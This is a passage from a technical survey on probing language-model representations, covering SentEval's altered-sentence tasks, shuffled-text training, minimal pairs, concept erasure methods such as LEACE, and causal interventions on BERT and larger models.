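*Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe* rebuilt all three altered-sentence tasks from Wikipedia in five languages. The researchers trained six encoders on English entailment problems. For each of the other languages, they then trained a copy of each encoder to give translated sentences the same embeddings as the English originals. The table shows the accuracy of the max-pooled recurrent encoder.

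| Task | English (%) | German (%) | Spanish (%) | French (%) | Russian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram shift | 54 | 57 | 55 | 53 | 57 |
| Semantic odd man out | 50 | 51 | 53 | 50 | 51 |
| Coordination inversion | 74 | 80 | 75 | 78 | 65 |

The bigram-shift scores are too close to 50 per cent to show whether free word order makes the task harder. The researchers concluded that none of their encoders had learned anything on semantic odd man out. The English result of 50 per cent is another reason to doubt the high 2018 scores, when the max-pooled BiLSTM trained on entailment reached 62.1 on sentences from novels.

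Russian has the lowest score on coordination inversion, but the structure of Russian clauses may not be the cause. The same encoder also did worst in Russian on entailment, and the researchers suspected that the Russian word vectors were poorly matched to the English ones. Every encoder was a copy of an English one, so the experiment cannot show whether Russian is harder to encode or its encoder was a poor copy.

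### Models trained on shuffled text

Removing information from a model's training can also show what a task requires. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Koustuv Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa models from scratch on Wikipedia and the Book Corpus. They trained one model on normal text and another on sentences whose words they had shuffled so that none stayed in its place. For three more models, they kept runs of two, three or four words intact and shuffled the runs. For the last model, they drew words at random according to their frequency, which also removed information about which words occur in the same sentence.

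They ran all ten SentEval tasks on the last layer of each model. These are the results for the altered-sentence tasks:

| Training text | Bigram shift (%) | Semantic odd man out (%) | Coordination inversion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81.8 | 58.4 | 70.9 |
| Runs of four words kept | 76.1 | 58.9 | 61.3 |
| Runs of three words kept | 77.4 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
| Runs of two words kept | 75.4 | 57.6 | 59.5 |
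| All words shuffled | 58.4 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| Random words | 57.4 | 50.1 | 56.3 |

Sinha and colleagues emphasised how well the models trained on shuffled text did across the suite, but results differ greatly among the three tasks. Shuffling all the words lowers the bigram shift score by 23 points, leaving the model barely better than one trained on random words. Keeping word pairs together recovers 17 of those points. Most of what normal training adds on this task can therefore be learned from very short stretches of text, which fits the suspicion that many of the swaps can be detected from odd word pairs.

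Word order in training hardly affects scores on semantic odd man out. The model trained with fully shuffled word order scores within 2 points of the normal one, while the model trained on random words scores at chance. Information about which words tend to occur in the same sentence seems to be enough for most of the normal model's modest score.

Coordination inversion shows the opposite pattern. Even with runs of four words intact, the score is still almost 10 points below the normal model's. This is the best evidence so far that high scores on the task depend on regularities that span more than a few words. However, the normal model may have seen many of the probing sentences in their original form, which could have given it an advantage.

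The researchers also used tests without a trained probe. They hid a word, such as a verb, and checked whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability than an incorrect one. On a set of sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb, the normal model was correct 91.2 per cent of the time and the fully shuffled one 59.0 per cent. On another set, the figures were 88.1 and 70.7 per cent. A third set showed almost no difference, but its results varied greatly between training runs. These tests showed the effects of shuffling more clearly than most of the probing tasks.

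In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that the shuffled models still had some information about word order. RoBERTa splits rare words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues had shuffled the text before this step. The pieces of each word therefore stayed in their normal order, so the models could still learn that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance.

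Ravishankar and colleagues trained a linear probe to decide which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 examples, it reached 80.4 per cent accuracy on the model trained on normal text and 71.8 per cent on the one trained on fully shuffled text. On a model trained without information about word positions, it scored 50.2 per cent. A model trained on shuffled text can thus preserve the order of the words it receives without learning which orders are normal. Bigram shift requires a model to do both, which explains why the same model does so badly on it.

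Ravishankar and colleagues also found practical tasks on which shuffling lowers scores more. In one, the model must work out whom "he" refers to in sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". After fine-tuning, the normal model scored 73.5 per cent and the fully shuffled one 62.9. But for much ordinary text, the words without their order may be nearly enough. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to put shuffled sentences back in order and found little or no loss on a standard set of language tasks. In *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024), the shuffled models did about as well as the normal one on word analogies, with small differences in both directions.

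### Larger collections and minimal pairs

Holmes, a benchmark that Andreas Waldis and colleagues published in 2024, also uses probing but covers far more phenomena than the SentEval tasks. According to *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025), it compares models of different sizes and designs by probing their internal representations. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) describes a shorter version, FlashHolmes, with nearly 200 datasets on word forms, syntax, meaning, discourse and reasoning. The paper cites Conneau and colleagues as one source for the syntax part. With more datasets, a single flawed one is less likely to decide a comparison, though its flaw remains.

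The other approach uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the property under test. The best-known collection is BLiMP, which *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes as 67 sets of sentences generated from templates. For each pair, researchers check whether a language model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. This method needs no probe, so no probe can learn the task from a training set.

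Comparing two versions of a sentence also removes most differences between sentences. Suppose a model assigns these invented log-probabilities:

| Sentence | Intact | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with common words | −60 | −75 |
| Long, with rare words | −90 | −104 |

The intact version always scores higher than its partner, so accuracy on the paired test is 100 per cent. But no single cut-off classifies all four sentences correctly, because the intact long sentence scores lower than the altered short one. The best cut-off gets three of the four right. In the 2018 tasks, the probe must classify each sentence without its partner, despite all such differences between sentences.

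*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of this effect on a Dutch collection of minimal pairs. The language model Gemma-2-9B gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than its partner in 86 per cent of pairs. When the researchers compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones from anywhere in the collection, the figure fell to 63 per cent, even after they adjusted for sentence length.

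Pairs are also useful when the probe sees only one sentence at a time. Wu and Ettinger included both versions of every sentence in their datasets. In the reordering tasks, the altered and intact halves therefore contained exactly the same words, and averaged word vectors scored 50.0 per cent. They reach 54.8 per cent on the 2018 coordination-inversion data, where each sentence appears in only one version. Pairing would have removed this unexplained advantage.

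Pairing does not remove every shortcut, because a swapped sentence still contains an odd word pair that its intact partner lacks. The altered version may also be acceptable. Swapping two words in "The man he knew was there" gives "The man knew he was there", which is also a good sentence. BLiMP avoids this problem by using templates that produce a known error, but its sentences are less natural than those from novels.

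### Grammar or low probability

Wang and colleagues also addressed the question that Wu and Ettinger had left open. They took 50,000 sentences from news and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting words, deleting them or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They trained linear probes on the last token's vectors in six language models, then tested the probes on BLiMP, CoLA and another collection of grammatical errors. The probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' probabilities did.

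On pairs that differed only in plausibility, by contrast, sentence probability did better than the probes. If the probes had merely detected improbable sentences, they should have done well there too. Their scores also correlated only weakly with sentence probability. A probe trained on crude edits can therefore learn something that carries over to real grammatical errors. The probes also worked across languages, though less well. For Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on English ranked a random acceptable sentence above a random unacceptable one 83 per cent of the time in Swedish and 65 per cent in Russian, compared with 66 and 47 per cent for probability.

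Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with an even simpler probe. Their probe, θ, was the difference between the average vector of grammatical sentences and that of ungrammatical ones. After centring the vectors, they classified a sentence with vector x as grammatical if θ·x was positive. Such a probe has very little capacity to learn a task by itself. Across 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters, it generalised to many kinds of grammatical error and, to some extent, to other languages.

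Li and Kim used a control that the 2018 tasks lack. They fitted probes to the vector just before the error in BLiMP sentences, which in a left-to-right model cannot contain any information about that error. The results were within 3 percentage points of those from shuffled labels. A similar check would suit bigram shift, because any success before the first swapped word would have to come from some other difference between the sentences. Researchers would have to make their own swaps, as Mohebbi and colleagues did for BERT.

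## Whether a model uses what a probe finds, from 2020

Even if a probe trained on crude edits also detects real grammatical errors, the model may not use the information the probe finds. Researchers have tested whether models use such information in two ways. Some trained encoders on tasks for which a property was useless and checked whether a probe could still find it. Others changed the property in a trained model's vectors and observed the output.

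### Properties the training task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy used the first approach. They selected about 70,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, an entailment dataset, so that both main verbs in each pair were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help distinguish entailment from contradiction. They built similar training sets in which every subject, or every object, was singular. They trained encoders on these sets and, for comparison, trained the same encoders on equally large samples of the full dataset. They then probed all the encoders with SentEval's tense and number tasks.

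| Encoder | Probing task | Property constant in training (%) | Property varied in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, mean | Tense | 82.79 | 82.93 |
| BiLSTM, mean | Subject number | 78.81 | 79.53 |
| BiLSTM, mean | Object number | 75.48 | 76.11 |
| BiLSTM, max | Subject number | 79.51 | 78.56 |
| BiLSTM, last token | Subject number | 78.90 | 81.52 |

Across the twelve combinations of encoder and task, the largest difference was 2.6 points. The encoders trained on data in which the property varied scored higher in ten of the twelve, so the training task may have contributed a little, but accuracy was nearly as high when the property did not vary.

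Most of the information the probes found came from the pretrained word vectors, since scores fell sharply when the encoders started from random ones. But even with random vectors, the mean-pooled BiLSTM scored 63.1 per cent on tense when tense was constant in training, about the same as when it varied (63.8), so the pretrained vectors do not fully explain the scores.

Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task to show that an encoder can preserve pure noise. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the second string counted as following from the first if both began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted the letter c at a random position in a randomly chosen half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained it. Shrinking the encoder from 600 units to 10 hardly affected performance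 on the main task but lowered the probe's accuracy, so spare capacity may be one reason encoders keep useless information.

These results show that a high probe score for a property does not mean the training task required that property. They do not show that ordinary entailment models ignore tense. "She slept" does not entail "She is sleeping", so a model trained on both tenses may well use the difference, even if it gets the same probe score as a model with no reason to use it.

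Ravichander and colleagues suggested that suppressing a property can be more informative when the model's performance stays the same than when it drops. Unchanged performance means the model did not need the property, whereas a drop may have occurred because the suppression damaged something else. The first conclusion requires complete suppression, which turned out to be hard to achieve.

### Removing a property from the vectors

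*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which removes a property from vectors without retraining the model. For a property with two values, the method works as follows.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Replace every vector h with h − (w·h)w, which deletes the part of h that lies along w.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and repeat, until no linear probe does better than always choosing the most common class.

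Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Then w·h = 2, and the new vector is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Its product with w is 0, so the first probe can no longer extract anything from it. One round is rarely enough, because other directions often capture part of the same property. The complete operation multiplies each vector by

P = Pₘ … P₁P₀, where Pᵢ = I − wᵢwᵢᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and wᵢ is the weight vector of the probe from round i.

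Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this method to test which properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed a property from the vectors in BERT's last layer, passed the altered vectors to its word-prediction layer and counted correct predictions. In the main experiment the words were visible, so BERT only had to reproduce them, which it did 94 per cent of the time.

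Deleting hundreds of directions from a 768-number vector would harm any model, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions as a control.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
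| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing the coarse parts of speech caused a drop of 32 points, while the random control caused a drop of less than 5, so most of the loss came from the particular directions removed. The comparison is nearly uninformative for grammatical relations, because only 30 of the 768 directions remained in either case.

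A second control tested whether removing the property had also removed other information. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the model as an additional input and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy recovered completely for coarse parts of speech, to 97.3 per cent. It reached only 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so removing those had also removed other information.

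A probe found the start of a phrase 85 per cent of the time, against 59 for guessing, yet removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT uses it in earlier layers. When BERT had to predict hidden words, however, removing the start and end of phrases lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than the random control did. It is therefore fairer to say that BERT hardly uses phrase boundaries in its last layer than that it does not use them.

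Elazar and colleagues also reported that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. Six properties are too few to establish this, since a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The more directions the method removed for a property, the larger the loss, without exception, so the ranking of the properties may partly reflect how much the method deleted.

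### Erasure with a formula

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the two class averages removed the target information about as well as 35 rounds of repeated projection, and changed the rest of the space less.

*LEACE* (2023) proved that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average vector. A linear predictor's average output for a class equals its output at that class's average vector. If the class averages are equal, the predictor's average output is therefore the same for every class, and any remaining variation can only add to its expected loss. The proof covers all convex loss functions, including the usual ones for training probes.

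Many edits would make the averages equal. The LEACE formula gives the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The formula first subtracts the average μ from x. The matrix W then whitens the vectors, so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result from x leaves a vector with no linear information about the label. For a label with two values, such as intact and altered, this removes at most one direction.

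The choice of removal method can change the conclusion about where a model uses a property. For part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still left some of the information decodable. Nullspace projection damaged word prediction most at layer 6, whereas the damage from LEACE was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11.

Because LEACE removes so little, it can be applied at every layer in turn, which prevents later layers from recovering the property. The researchers removed part-of-speech information this way from several language models. The table shows the models' loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

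| Model | Unchanged | Random directions removed | Parts of speech removed | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The paper presents this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, but the result for Pythia 12B suggests caution. After the removal, it predicted text worse than a model that ignores context and uses only token frequencies. Losing parts of speech should not make all context useless, so the intervention probably disrupted other things too. The random control does not rule this out, because the model may rely much less on a randomly chosen direction than on one that separates nouns from verbs.

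### Setting a property to another value

A drop in performance after removing a property is hard to interpret because most kinds of damage would cause one. Setting the property to a different value is a sharper test because a model that uses the property should then give a particular wrong answer.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested how BERT chooses between "is" and "are". They used nullspace projection to find directions b₁, …, bₖ that separate singular from plural subjects, and then changed the vectors by

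h̃ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ), where λⱼ = h·bⱼ

With α = 1, this removes number, as before. With α = 2, it reflects the vector to the opposite side. In the earlier example, (2, 1) becomes (−0.4, −2.2), and its product with w changes from 2 to −2. *MidSteer* (2026) treats the two operations as variants of one problem. Erasure makes the covariance between vector and label zero, and switching reverses its sign.

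The test sentences had a clause between subject and verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire is happy". With the verb hidden, BERT chose the correct form 91.7 per cent of the time. After the intervention on all positions at layer 8, it chose the wrong form 84.6 per cent of the time. If the intervention had only destroyed information about number, accuracy should have fallen to about 50 per cent. Instead, BERT usually chose the verb as if the subject had the opposite number, which general damage would be unlikely to cause.

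Hao and Linzen also checked for side effects. Changing the same directions in words other than nouns and verbs did not impair BERT's predictions for those words, whereas changing eight random directions multiplied perplexity by about 53. They found similar results in 25 other BERT models trained from different random weights.

The location of the intervention mattered. Changing only the subject's vector at layer 8 left 57.5 per cent of the verbs correct. Many sentences contained a second clue, such as "admires" in "The author that admires the teachers is happy", and in these BERT spread information about number over several positions. In layers 10 to 12, directions learned from the subject's position had no effect, but with directions learned from the hidden verb's position, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6 per cent. Testing only the first set would have suggested that the upper layers do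 not use number. Hao and Linzen warn that their method cannot prove that a model does not use a linear encoding.

The earlier paper *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) tested whether BERT uses clause boundaries to choose a verb's form. In a sentence such as "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" agrees with "skater" because it lies outside the clause "the officers love". If BERT's vector for the hidden verb is changed to place the verb inside that clause, BERT should favour "are", to match "officers". A probe could decode the clause boundary at every layer, but changing this information had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. The peak in probe accuracy at layer 9 on bigram shift and coordination inversion is therefore not evidence that BERT uses the information there.

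Models also differ in how much they use the information a probe finds. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model encodes which broader category a concept belongs to. In Llama 3.1 8B, this information was easy to decode, and changing it changed the predicted words. In Qwen3 14B, decoding often worked reasonably well, but changing the information had only a weak effect on the predicted words.

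### What an intervention can get wrong

Removing a property may also remove features correlated with it. If plural subjects in the training sentences are mostly groups of people, the direction for "plural" will partly encode "people", and deleting it will affect both. A probe's direction may also combine features that the model uses with features that it ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a vector into many separate features, to examine a probe for true and false statements. The features that best matched the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that influenced the model's behaviour. They identified substantially more of the influential features by combining the probe with statistics on how the features activate.

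Conversely, a removal may leave traces. LEACE guarantees only that linear predictors fail. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a property can be hidden from linear predictors overall but still leak within subgroups. In coordination inversion, for example, a number in the embedding might be 1 for altered "and" sentences and −1 for intact ones, with the signs reversed for "but" sentences. If the two connectives are equally common, the number has the same average for altered and intact sentences, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. Any later layer with access to the connective could still recover the label.

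*Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of non-linear probes to decide what to change to remove such traces. This helps against probes of that kind, but according to the LEACE paper, it is probably impossible to remove all non-linear traces without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. If a removal appears to do no harm, the model may therefore not need the property, or it may obtain it from elsewhere.

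Interventions can also produce vectors that never occur in the model's normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's normal vectors all lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from its center. They found such shifts with three common methods, including one that only moves vectors along the difference between two averages.

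A shift doesn't undermine a claim about the model's output if the direction of the shift has no effect on later layers. It is a serious problem if the unusual vector activates a normally inactive pathway, because the output may then change exactly as predicted but for the wrong reason. Hao and Linzen's strongest results are open to this objection because they used α = 5, which turns each coordinate λ into −4λ instead of −λ. However, smaller values of α, down to 2, gave qualitatively the same results with weaker effects.

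Grant and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who showed how an intervention can create a causal effect from parts that the model does not use. In an invented example, the first value in a vector is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, but has no influence on later layers. The second value is always 0 in normal use, although later layers would respond if it changed. A singular sentence is then (−1, 0) and a plural one is (1, 0). Replacing the singular vector's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the plural vector's component gives (0, 1). Because the second value has changed, the output changes too, and the experiment seems to have found the direction that the model uses for grammatical number, even though the model uses neither value in normal operation.

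One way to avoid unnatural vectors is not to move them at all. In their study of Pythia's training, Wang and colleagues measured how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes along a probe's directions. They calculated the share π of the squared loss gradient that falls within those directions and compared it with the share expected for k random directions out of d:

log₂(π / (k/d))

If one direction out of 1,000 accounts for 0.8 per cent of the squared gradient, the result is log₂ 8 = 3. They then subtracted the same quantity for a probe trained on arbitrary labels. During training, probe accuracy usually rose and stayed high, while this sensitivity often peaked early and then declined. The first peak came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger. The loss can therefore become much more or less dependent on those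 directions while the probe score stays stable. But sensitivity does not show whether the output would change as expected from the grammar.

### When any network fits any algorithm

Causal abstraction extends the method from single properties to whole algorithms. Researchers propose an algorithm with intermediate variables, look for those variables in the network, and test the match by swapping their values between two inputs.

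The text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm would store one variable, whether the giver was mentioned first or second, and then name the other person. To test whether a language model works this way, researchers run it on two texts that differ in this variable. They use a learned map to rearrange the hidden state so that the variable has its own set of coordinates. They then copy the coordinates that supposedly store the variable from one run into the other, and check whether the model now names the person that the algorithm predicts.

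*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task if the map is unrestricted. The main assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden states, so the hidden state preserves the whole input. A powerful enough map can then itself calculate the variable and choose a hidden state that produces the required output.

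In experiments that went beyond the theorem, a non-linear map fitted the algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave a near-perfect fit at every stage of training, even though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained.

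This revives the dispute over how powerful a probe should be. Linear interventions such as Hao and Linzen's avoid the theorem only by assuming that the model encodes the property linearly. If it does not, they can fail to detect that the model uses the property, so their negative results are much weaker evidence than their positive ones. I think the positive results remain good evidence, particularly when the output changes to a specific wrong answer and the controls show few side effects.

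### The case for plain probing

The criticism in the causal studies applies to using probes to explain a model's behaviour. Conneau and colleagues built their suite mainly to compare sentence embeddings, and probes have advantages for that purpose.

People often train a new classifier on a sentence embedding and ignore the model's original output. That classifier is in the same position as a probe, so a probe score directly estimates what information is available to it. In that case, it doesn't matter whether a translation model's own decoder used word order. Ravichander and colleagues accept this point, writing that when people use embeddings for later tasks, probing can show what information the embeddings contain, however it got there.

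Probes also make it possible to compare very different encoders. Removing a property changes the French sentences produced with a translation encoder and the hidden words predicted by BERT, but there is no common scale for these two effects. A bigram-shift probe can use the same sentences and labels for both encoders, so the comparison does not depend on what they were trained to produce. It still requires an untrained baseline and the same kind of probe for both.

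Interventions usually begin with a probe. Hao and Linzen, as well as Ravfogel and colleagues, found the directions they changed with iterative nullspace projection, which consists of a series of probes. Elazar and colleagues present amnesic probing as an extension of ordinary probing, and it makes sense only for properties that a probe can predict. In their survey, Barez and colleagues say that probing alone generally does not provide the kind of understanding that mechanistic interpretability aims for, but they also describe studies that use interventions to validate directions found by probes.

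*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* notes that replacing a vector can show that it affects the answer, but not whether it carries the relevant information or only passes on an intermediate signal. A probe can help to distinguish these cases. Because a probe may detect a correlated feature instead of the property itself, *Beyond Decodability* proposes the reverse procedure, which reconstructs a model's vectors from known features.

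The defence fails only when researchers also claim that the model itself relies on the property. Researchers can therefore use a high score on the three altered-sentence tasks to justify choosing one embedding over another for a later classifier, but not to explain how BERT processes a sentence.

### What it would mean to remove "was altered"

The philosophy paper *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a model represents a property. The model's vectors must carry information about the property, the model must also use that information for its task, and it must be possible for a vector to misrepresent the property.

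A successful probe satisfies the first criterion. For the second, Harding requires an intervention that makes probes for the property less certain, leaves probes for other properties nearly unchanged and worsens the output "in an expected way". Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing information about grammatical number changes both to 50 per cent, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, its answer may be worse, but the change has nothing to do with number.

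To illustrate misrepresentation, his third criterion, Harding imagines a version of BERT, fine-tuned to judge acceptability, that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One explanation would be that its vector for "waltzes" encodes a verb. This explanation would be supported if changing the encoding to a noun led BERT to accept the sentence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion and also objects to tying representation to a single task, because doing so makes claims about representation less general. Neither objection undermines the practical test of whether a model uses the information.

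This test is harder to apply to bigram shift, semantic odd man out and coordination inversion than to grammatical number, because their labels record only whether a sentence was edited. A plural subject requires a plural verb, but no rule determines what a model should do with an edited sentence, especially one that still reads well. A sensible experiment would therefore treat the label as a stand-in for something the model could use, such as odd word order, and test only edited sentences that people find odd.

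The place of the intervention also needs care. BERT never receives the mean-pooled vector that many probes use, because researchers calculate it afterwards. Changing that vector cannot affect BERT's output. But the mean has a convenient property. For any direction w and word vectors h₁, …, hₙ,

w·(h₁ + … + hₙ)/n = (w·h₁ + … + w·hₙ)/n

Deleting w from every word vector therefore also deletes it from the mean, and changes to the word vectors do affect the following layers. The translation encoders of 2018 are simpler in this respect because their decoders use the sentence embedding directly.

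Each task would need its own output. For bigram shift, one could fine-tune BERT to judge acceptability, then change the bigram-shift signal in a middle layer. If BERT uses the signal, it should accept "What you are doing out there?" when the signal is set to "intact" and reject "What are you doing out there?" when it is set to "altered". Setting the signal to "intact" in sentences with a wrong verb form would test whether it is specific to word order. If it is, BERT should still reject them.

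For semantic odd man out, one could ask a current language model whether any word in a sentence is out of place. It should answer yes for the sentence whose narrator "wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful." If the model uses the signal that a probe finds, changing that signal at "spoonful" to "intact" should change the answer to no without affecting the model's answers to other questions about the sentence.

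Coordination inversion allows a test of whether BERT uses what a probe finds, without fine-tuning or questions. When BERT fills the gap in "I cut myself … the glass broke", the order of the clauses should make it favour "because" over "and". If BERT uses the clause-order signal found by the probe, setting that signal to "original order" at the gap should shift some probability back to "and". The directions for this change would have to come from vectors at the gap, because Hao and Linzen's intervention failed badly in the upper layers when they took directions from the wrong position.

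All three experiments would need two controls, one that removes a random direction and one for simple frequency. In bigram shift, the second control could remove the direction that best predicts how rare a sentence's rarest word pair is. If that changed BERT's judgments as much as removing the probe's direction did, the experiment would show that BERT uses word-pair statistics, not grammar.

The intervention studies by Elazar, Ravfogel, Hao and their colleagues did not include any of the three tasks, and no published attempt to remove or reverse the "was altered" property is known. Lesion experiments on language models in 2026 are a coarser test, since switching off part of a network can affect many properties at once. Bigram-shift accuracy rises after fine-tuning on CoLA, which may mean that the model uses odd word order to judge acceptability, or only that fine-tuning makes this information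 easier to decode.

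## The three tasks in large language models: layers, intrinsic dimension and brain recordings, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers ran the altered-sentence tasks on language models that process text from left to right, such as Llama and Pythia. They mostly wanted to learn what a model's different layers do, rather than which encoder is best. They passed each sentence through the model, stored one vector per layer, and trained a separate probe on each layer's vectors. The models were open, had at most 14 billion parameters, and were released between 2022 and 2024. They are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

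### Why the last token matters

In BERT, every token can attend to all the others, but in a left-to-right model, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. This makes first-token pooling useless. For example, "What are you doing out there?" and its altered version both begin with "What", so their first-token vectors are identical at every layer. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used the last token to represent a text because only that token's vector can depend on the whole text, and because the model predicts the next token from it.

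Mean pooling is also possible, but the average then includes vectors computed before the model reached the alteration. In "We 're married getting", the vectors for "We" and "'re" are the same as in the intact sentence, and only the later vectors can reflect the swap.

Reading order also affects which words' vectors can contain evidence of an inversion. In BERT, much of the evidence was in the connective's vector. In a left-to-right model, the vector for "but" in "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories" cannot depend on the second clause, so most of the evidence has to be in the vectors of later words.

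The last token of a sentence is usually a full stop, where the model predicts the start of the next sentence. A swap ten words earlier may matter little for that prediction. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last-token vector loses no information, so a low score would show only that the swap is hard for a probe to detect.

### Intrinsic dimension

Cheng and colleagues studied OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral models, each with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. They measured how the intrinsic dimension of the vectors changes from layer to layer. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent quantities needed to locate a point within the set. Points along a coiled wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, although the wire occupies three-dimensional space, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate each one.

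One can estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows roughly as rᵈ. If rₖ is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, then doubling the number of neighbours gives

2 = (r₂ₖ / rₖ)ᵈ, and so d = log 2 / log(r₂ₖ / rₖ)

The intrinsic dimension d is about 2 if the 64th neighbour is 1.41 times as far away as the 32nd, and about 20 if it is only 1.035 times as far. Cheng and colleagues used a statistical version of this calculation on sets of 10,000 text excerpts, each 20 tokens long. The excerpts came from the Book Corpus, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, a large collection of training text.

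The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, far below the representations' 4,096 dimensions, and peaked in the middle of every model. In most models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, but in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. With shuffled text, the intrinsic dimension stayed low across all layers. In Pythia, the peak grew during training. The peak therefore seems to reflect something the models learned about ordinary text, but the measure does not show what that is.

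Cheng and colleagues ran the SentEval tasks on every layer, using a probe with 200 hidden units. They dropped the tense and number tasks because accuracy was close to its maximum at all layers, which suggested that the probe was using shortcuts. They also dropped tree depth and top constituents because the results were hard to interpret, perhaps because the models do not process sentences the way a parser does. This left the three altered-sentence tasks as their only probing evidence about syntax and meaning.

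Accuracy on sentence length began to fall sharply at or shortly before the start of the peak. Accuracy on the altered-sentence tasks generally reached or came close to its maximum within the peak, then stayed fairly constant. Cheng and colleagues concluded that a model first completes a full syntactic and semantic analysis of its input in the layers of the peak.

In most of the models, the peak covers nearly half the layers, so the probing scores could easily level off there by coincidence. OPT provides better evidence, because both its peak and the rise in its scores come later. The paper shows the accuracies only as curves, so one cannot compare them precisely with BERT's 87.0 per cent on bigram shift.

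The control for the probes is less informative than it seems. Cheng and colleagues shuffled the labels, and accuracy fell to chance. They concluded that the information was in the models and not in the probes. But any probe would fall to chance with shuffled labels, because the sentences seldom recur. Testing an untrained model as well would have helped. They measured the intrinsic dimension of Pythia at several stages of training but did not report probing scores for those stages.

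### Coordinated and nested clauses

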